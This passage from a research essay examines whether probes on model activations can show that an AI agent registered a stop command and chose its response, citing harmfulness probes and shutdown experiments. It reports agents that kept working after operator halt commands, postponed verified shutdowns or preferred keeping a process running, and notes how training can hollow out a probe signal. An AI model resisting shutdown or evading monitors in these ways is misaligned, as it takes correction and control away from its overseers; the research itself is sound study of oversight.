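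Anthropic has tested a similar arrangement on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that looks for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes. If the score passes a cutoff, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights.

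Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange can begin harmlessly. Standard training would penalize the probe for correctly giving those opening tokens a low score. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to obtain $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, then weight each position's contribution to the loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

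where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Positions that the probe scores as harmless then count for little. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty. In tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, both the averaging and the weighting made the probe more accurate, and so did reading all layers instead of a few.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the full system on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05 percent, or 50 of every 100,000 exchanges. The system could tolerate so many false alarms from the probe because they required only a little extra computation. The paper does not report how many of the final flags were correct.

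Good results in deployment do not show that a probe reads the model's own recognition of harm. Both companies trained their probes to predict labels for the content, and such a probe can use information that the model never uses in deciding how to reply. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe agreed less with an external classifier than two external classifiers agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. The probe may therefore have had access to how Claude interpreted the exchange, but it also differed from the classifiers in design and drew on a different model. Training the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same exchanges would help separate these explanations. If that probe did equally well, its success would depend on information that any capable model extracts from the text, and would be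 weak evidence of what Claude in particular had recognized.

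## What would verify that a command was registered and that the model chose its response?

Suppose an operator tells an AI agent to stop, and the agent continues. It may have missed the command, or it may have registered the command and continued anyway. Verifying that it registered the command and chose its response requires different evidence for each of four claims: that it processed the command's text, represented its meaning, used that representation, and selected its response in light of it.

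### Four claims and their evidence

Researchers can check that a model processed the text of a command by saving the exact input and comparing the model's activations with those from a run without the command. This is worth checking because text can be lost before it reaches the model. For example, the office agents that Zhou and colleagues tested received only the two most recent screenshots.

If the model represented the command's meaning, some internal state should distinguish the command from similar text with a different meaning, and should still do so when the command is reworded.

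To show that the model used this state, researchers have to change it and see what else changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this kind that Harding proposed in 2023, under which a system represents something only if it uses the information to perform a task. The criterion applies to one task at a time, so a model could represent a command for one task and not for another.

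For a model to select a response in light of a command, its representation of the command must have affected that particular response, not just been used in some way. A different command should also have led to a suitably different response.

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, check the health of a server, and sent a halt message after their first or second command. When the message arrived in the conversation, all 20 final reports mentioned it, but no agent had stopped. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was most of the remaining work. The models used the halt message when they wrote their reports, but there is no evidence that it affected which command they chose next. Munirathinam concludes that the agents understood the request and declined to act on it, but they may not have used it at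 all until they wrote their reports.

For harmful requests, the evidence for the four claims stands as follows:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model processed the text | Activations differ when the request is absent | Shown |
| It represented the harm | A signal separates requests with matched wording and works on new ones | Shown for groups of requests in several models, but uncertain for single requests |
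| It used that representation | Changing the signal affects behavior more than random changes do | Shown in some models |
| It selected its response in light of the harm | The signal affects that response, and a harmless request would have led to a different one | Partly shown for refusals, not for compliance |

Patching harmful content between matched requests changes the refusal signal, which supports the claim that a model chooses its response when it refuses. To support the same claim when a model complies, experiments would have to show that the representation of harm affected the decision but was outweighed by something else. Existing experiments do not show this, and a model can recognize harm without weighing it against anything. For example, when Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction, the model stopped refusing but its moral judgments hardly changed.

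### Varying the command and the response separately

A test of all four claims could start from the method Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) used to study stop commands in *ShutdownMod*. They took recorded runs of coding agents, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted a stop command and let a model continue. Seven models, six commands, ten insertion points and 150 tasks gave 63,000 tests. The study recorded only behavior, but researchers using an open-weight model could read activations too. They could also replay the same history, replacing only the command with a different message.

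Let $\mathbf{m}_{cr}$ be the mean activation for one combination of command and response, where $c$ is 1 for a stop command and 0 for a matched message, and $r$ is 1 if the agent stops and 0 if it continues. The direction for the command, with the response held fixed, is

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{command}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathbf{m}_{11}-\mathbf{m}_{01}) + (\mathbf{m}_{10}-\mathbf{m}_{00})\big],$$

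and the direction for the response, with the command held fixed, is

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{response}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\mathbf{m}_{11}-\mathbf{m}_{10}) + (\mathbf{m}_{01}-\mathbf{m}_{00})\big].$$

Some models would provide many examples of both complying and failing to comply with a stop command. In a version of the test where agents could not verify who had sent the command, the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 47.5 percent of 300 tests on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Cases of an agent stopping without a command are harder to find, and would have to come from points where the task was already complete.

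The comparison also has to control for progress through the task. When Qwen could verify the command, its non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 percent near the start of the recorded run to 2.9 percent near the end. A probe trained to separate stopping from continuing could learn just how far the run had advanced, so researchers should compare responses at similar points in the same tasks. But they cannot match everything, because if the history and the command are identical, a reading before the reply can at best show how likely the model is to stop. The same limit applies to refusals in reasoning models.

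#### Matching the words and changing the meaning

One of the six commands was "Stop now, please. Do not continue with the task." Swapping "stop" and "continue" produces a message with the same words that tells the agent to carry on. A probe that detects only vocabulary could not distinguish the two messages. Negation is a hard test for probes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier work on probes meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the test included negated sentences, even though the probes had been trained on some other negations.

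The same words can come from the operator or appear in a file the agent reads. Biyani and colleagues planted one of their stop commands in data files, code and query results, where the agent should have ignored it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Qwen in none. A representation of being told to stop by the operator should be weaker for the planted text than for the operator's command, while a detector of stop-related words would respond equally to both.

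Researchers should also test probes on commands left out of training. They could fit a probe on five of the six commands and test it on the sixth, which says only that the requesting team has cancelled the task and will not merge the changes. The message never mentions stopping, so the model has to infer that it should stop.

#### Changing the signal

Researchers would next copy only the command signal into the run with the matched message. In one version of that run, they would ask whether the operator wants the agent to stop. In another, they would let the agent take its next action. Half of the questions should instead ask whether the operator wants the agent to continue, as in balanced reply inversion. If the judgment changes but the action does not, the model represents the command without connecting the command to its actions.

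An increase in stopping does not by itself show that the model registered the command and chose its response. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that keep searching for information after judging the results useless. Telling Qwen3-8B that it was allowed to stop made it stop earlier, but the timing did not depend on the evidence. Researchers should therefore also add the signal when the command concerns another process, since an agent that responds to the command's meaning should then continue.

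### Activations during shutdown scenarios

Few studies have recorded a model's activations while it handles a shutdown, and none seem to have done so for an agent that receives a stop command mid-task. The closest experiment is in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026). The model read short invented scenarios and chose between accepting the shutdown and keeping the process running. The options were labeled A and B, and each scenario appeared with the options in both orders.

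A classifier using three layers detected 72 of 96 new shutdown scenarios and wrongly flagged 8 of 96 others. Davaripour then tried to change the model's answers by steering at one layer. The steering direction came from the gradient of the model's preference for keeping the process running, which gives the change in activation that raises this preference fastest. For each detected scenario in which the model preferred to keep the process running, Davaripour steered in the opposite direction at up to five strengths and kept the weakest one that reversed the answer. The answer reversed in 2 of 84 cases.

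The steering produced few reversals, which could mean that the model represented the shutdown but barely connected it to its answer. The steering could also have missed the connection, because it used a different direction from the classifier, at a layer that may not have been the best one. The classifier, in turn, may have detected shutdown only as a topic.

Even the two successes are ambiguous, because steering may have changed the model's choice of letter rather than its decision about the shutdown. In both scenarios, the unsteered model had already accepted the shutdown when the options appeared in the other order, so it had picked the same letter both times, and steering changed that letter in one order. Davaripour averaged the direction over both orders, which should cancel a simple preference for one letter. Applying the same steering in the other order would directly test whether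 it acts on the letter. If so, the model should switch from accepting the shutdown to avoiding it there. Davaripour also acknowledges that the study lacks a comparison with random directions given the same five attempts.

### When the signal is missing

If a probe finds no sign of a command, the probe may have failed where the model succeeded. *DirectProbe* (2021) points out that the choice of classifier, the training method and even the starting values affect what a probe reveals. A probe can only set a lower limit on the information in the activations. Let $T$ be whether the text contains a command, $R$ the activations, and $L$ the probe's expected log loss in bits, which measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the truth. Then

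$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - L,$$

where $I(T;R)$ is the information that the activations carry about the command and $H(T)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at them. With equal numbers of commands and matched messages, $H(T)$ is one bit. A probe that always answers "50 percent" has a loss of one bit, so the lower limit is zero. The activations might contain no information about the command, or all of it in a form that the probe cannot read.

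*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) disputes the common advice always to prefer simple probes. The better choice depends on the conclusion being tested. When a powerful probe finds no signal, that is stronger evidence that the signal is absent, because such a probe is less likely to miss it. But finding a signal with a simple probe is stronger evidence that the model has computed the meaning, since a powerful probe might compute it from traces of the words.

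#### Cases in which the model is known to have registered the command

To measure how often a probe misses a registered command, researchers need cases where other evidence, such as obedience, shows that the model registered it. In Munirathinam's server task, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of the 20 runs that included a halt message, but finished the task in all ten runs without one.

Evidence from disobedient agents would be more useful, because the disputed cases involve disobedience. Biyani and colleagues gave their agents a tool for checking the signature on a stop command. An agent that uses the tool has evidently registered that someone is asking it to stop. In their tests on recorded developer sessions, 60.8 percent of non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed the command was genuine.

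If a probe detected the command in 59 out of 59 such cases, researchers could rule out a miss rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. But the miss rate might be higher in disputed cases, because an agent that never mentions the command has probably represented it less strongly than one that stops to check a signature.

Another independent check is to ask the model to repeat what it was told, although this can fail too. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to decode and restate disguised requests, their scoring rule at first rejected answers with a single wrong word. Correcting the rule changed 328 results, all from failure to success. They had also recorded the model as not having decoded the request in conditions that their probe could not read. They now mark these conditions as unmeasured, and a study of stop commands would need the same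 third category.

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any reading, that the model registered the command. If the probe misses a fraction $m$ of registered commands and gives a false signal in a fraction $f$ of the other cases, then

$$P(\text{registered}\mid\text{no signal}) = \frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a probe had the error rates of Davaripour's classifier, with $m$ at 25 percent and $f$ at 8.3 percent. If the probability of registration was 50 percent beforehand, a missing signal would lower it to 21 percent. But if it was 90 percent because the command was clearly visible, a missing signal would lower it only to 71 percent.

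### Three reasons why an agent might continue

*AgentAbstain* (2026) suggests separating awareness failures, in which an agent does not recognize a constraint, from compliance failures, in which it recognizes the constraint but does not follow it. This distinction is a hypothesis based on 25 individual cases. A compliance failure can occur because the agent registers the command without connecting it to its next action, or because the command makes stopping more likely but is outweighed by something else, such as the unfinished task.

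These explanations predict different readings:

| Reading or test | Missed the command | Registered it, but did not connect it to the action | Registered and overrode it | Does a method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command signal at the command itself | Absent | Present | Present | Yes |
| Command signal just before the next action | Absent | Present or absent | Present | Yes |
| Strengthening the command signal | More stopping | No change | More stopping | Yes |
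| Making the unfinished task less important | Same effect as without a command | Same effect as without a command | Larger effect than without a command | Yes |
| A sign that the model compared the command with the task and rejected it | Absent | Absent | Present, if the model makes such a comparison | No |

The first three methods work only on models whose activations researchers can read. No existing method can take the last reading on any model, because nobody has established what such a comparison would look like in activations.

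A small numerical example shows why the interventions matter. Let the log-odds that an agent stops be $z = wc - t$, where $c$ is the strength of the command signal, $w$ is the strength of its connection to the action, and $t$ is the pull of the unfinished task. Set $t = 6$. An agent that missed the command has $c = 0$ and $w = 4$, one that failed to connect it has $c = 1$ and $w = 0$, and one that overrode it has $c = 1$ and $w = 4$. Their probabilities of stopping are:

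| Condition | Missed | Not connected | Overrode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12% |
| Command signal raised by 1 | 12% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Pull of the task lowered to 1 | 27% | 27% | 95% |

On a single run, all three agents would most likely continue, but the two interventions would tell them apart. Real signals may not add up this neatly, so researchers should first try the tests on agents whose condition they know. They could create such agents by deleting the command from the input, or by editing a model, as Reblitz-Richardson edited OLMo, so that it still makes a judgment but no longer acts on it. To produce an override, they could tell an agent that finishing the task takes priority over requests to stop.

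#### What the agents write

Some agents in the *ShutdownMod* tests seemed to override the command. The model Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it, saying it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Across the three sets of tasks, 12.0 to 25.8 percent of non-compliant responses put the task first. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons do not establish an agent's motivation. On one set, SWE-bench Verified, 52.1 percent of non-compliant responses gave no reason.

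An agent may also register a command but misunderstand it. Kimi was told that it had nearly used up its budget and must terminate, and it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly before the budget ran out. It had apparently read the order to stop as a deadline. A probe for budget warnings would count this command as registered, but a probe for stop commands should not.

A model's silence about an instruction is no easier to interpret. In Munirathinam's experiment, when the halt message appeared in the output of a command instead of in the conversation, none of the 20 final reports mentioned it. The agents may have missed it, or they may have noticed it and left it out because they had learned to distrust instructions in tool output, where an attacker could plant them.

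#### Continuing without deciding to

The absence of a refusal signal does not show that a model decided to comply, because it may comply by default when nothing prevents it. For an agent in the middle of a task, the default is to continue. When Biyani and colleagues removed the verification tool, in 385 of 502 non-compliant responses the agent carried on with the task without stopping or formally postponing or rejecting the command.

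Researchers could look for a decision to continue despite a command by comparing runs in which the model continues after a stop command with runs in which it continues after a matched message that isn't a command. They would then subtract the ordinary command signal from the difference. What remains might represent the decision, but it could also be a by-product of how later layers transform the command signal.

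Conversely, a signal that precedes a refusal may only prepare the model to say "no". Stop commands can test this because an agent can disobey them without saying no. On SWE-bench Verified, agents formally postponed or rejected the command in only 17 percent of non-compliant responses. In most of the others, they went straight to the next step of the task. A signal for the selected response should predict disobedience whether or not the agent states it. It should also keep working when arbitrary codes for stopping and continuing are swapped between trials.

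### What happens when training targets the signal

The value of a signal as evidence depends on how much more often it appears when the model has registered a command than when it has not:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{registered})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{not registered})}.$$

With rates of 75 and 8.3 percent, this ratio is 9. Suppose developers then train the model to show the signal after every stop command, and the rates rise to 95 and 80 percent, perhaps because the model now produces the signal whenever the word "stop" appears. The probe now misses fewer registered commands, but the ratio falls to 1.2, so a positive reading is almost no evidence that the model registered a command.

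The readings in *HARC* have this weakness when the request is harmful. The fine-tuning experiment by Zhao and colleagues is less open to the objection because it did not target the harmfulness signal, so the training did not directly push the model to preserve it.

Training on a signal can also improve recognition itself, which should raise the readings. To tell whether recognition has improved, researchers need measures that the training did not target, such as the model's answers to direct questions, the effect of interventions, or a second probe built from other data and layers. A second probe is only partly independent, since training that moves activations along one direction can move them along related ones. Using probe readings to choose which version of a model to release also makes them less reliable, though to a lesser degree than training, because it favors versions that happen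 to score well.

Even training that doesn't target a signal can make a probe fitted before that training unreliable. Supervised fine-tuning rotated OLMo's moral subspace by about 40 degrees. If a single direction rotated that far and nothing else changed, a probe along the old direction would measure only about three-quarters of the original difference. With its old cutoff, the probe could miss cases that the model still represented as clearly as before. Refitting the probe after each round of training would correct this.

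### Do "belief" and "choice" fit these measurements?

Zhao and colleagues call their harmfulness score a belief, which some philosophical theories allow. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a tradition in which representation depends on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is directly relevant to whether a model represents something. But belief must require more than carrying information, because a thermometer carries information about temperature without believing anything.

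Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to different degrees. It should be accurate on facts the model can be expected to have learned. It should be coherent, so that rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change the reading. It should also be uniform, working the same way across subjects, and the model should use it.

The harmfulness signal meets some of these conditions better than others. It is accurate on plain requests but much less so on the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 accept. Persuasive rewording can reverse it, which is evidence against coherence unless the rewording also changes what the user is asking for. Its direction differs between kinds of harm, so it is only partly uniform. Reply inversion provides evidence of use, though not in every model. "Belief-like" is a fair description in the best cases, but it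 overstates what a single reading on a single request shows.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject skeptics' argument that a language model believes nothing because it only predicts the next word. They say this confuses a system's goal with the means by which it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track truth, or harm, because this improves its predictions. This argument does not show whether a given model does so.

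The word "choice" is harder to defend, because choosing normally involves preferences. Economists can learn what people believe and want by offering them bets, but a model can't receive winnings, and it is unclear whether it would care about them. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that models had preferences, partly because models did little except produce text. This reason is weaker for agents that use tools to work through long tasks, although acting over many steps does not by itself require stable preferences.

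Writers on shutdown differ on whether to describe a model's response as a choice. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an instruction as one more consideration that the model weighs, which treats the response as a kind of choice. Davaripour uses "keep" and "stop" only as labels for behavior and says they imply no motive or intention. *The Law of Stop* also notes that a model's output becomes an action only when a surrounding program executes it. In Munirathinam's experiments, a program that ended the run as soon as a halt message appeared stopped all 120 agents, while 23 percent stopped when the decision was left to the model.

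In a modest sense, a model chooses its response if it represents the command, could have responded differently, and responds as it does partly because of that representation. The tests above could establish this, though more for a model's tendencies than for a single run, because sampling introduces chance. In the numerical example, the agent that overrides the command still stops in 12 percent of runs, and a random draw determines which ones.

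In a stronger sense, choosing to continue would mean that the agent prefers finishing its work to obeying the operator. That preference should appear across different kinds of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B disobeyed 0.9 percent of stop commands on SWE-bench Verified and 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. Many of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench called the command suspicious, but few used the tool that could have shown whether it was genuine. If those stated reasons are accurate, the difference between the benchmarks came more from doubt about the command than from a preference for finishing.
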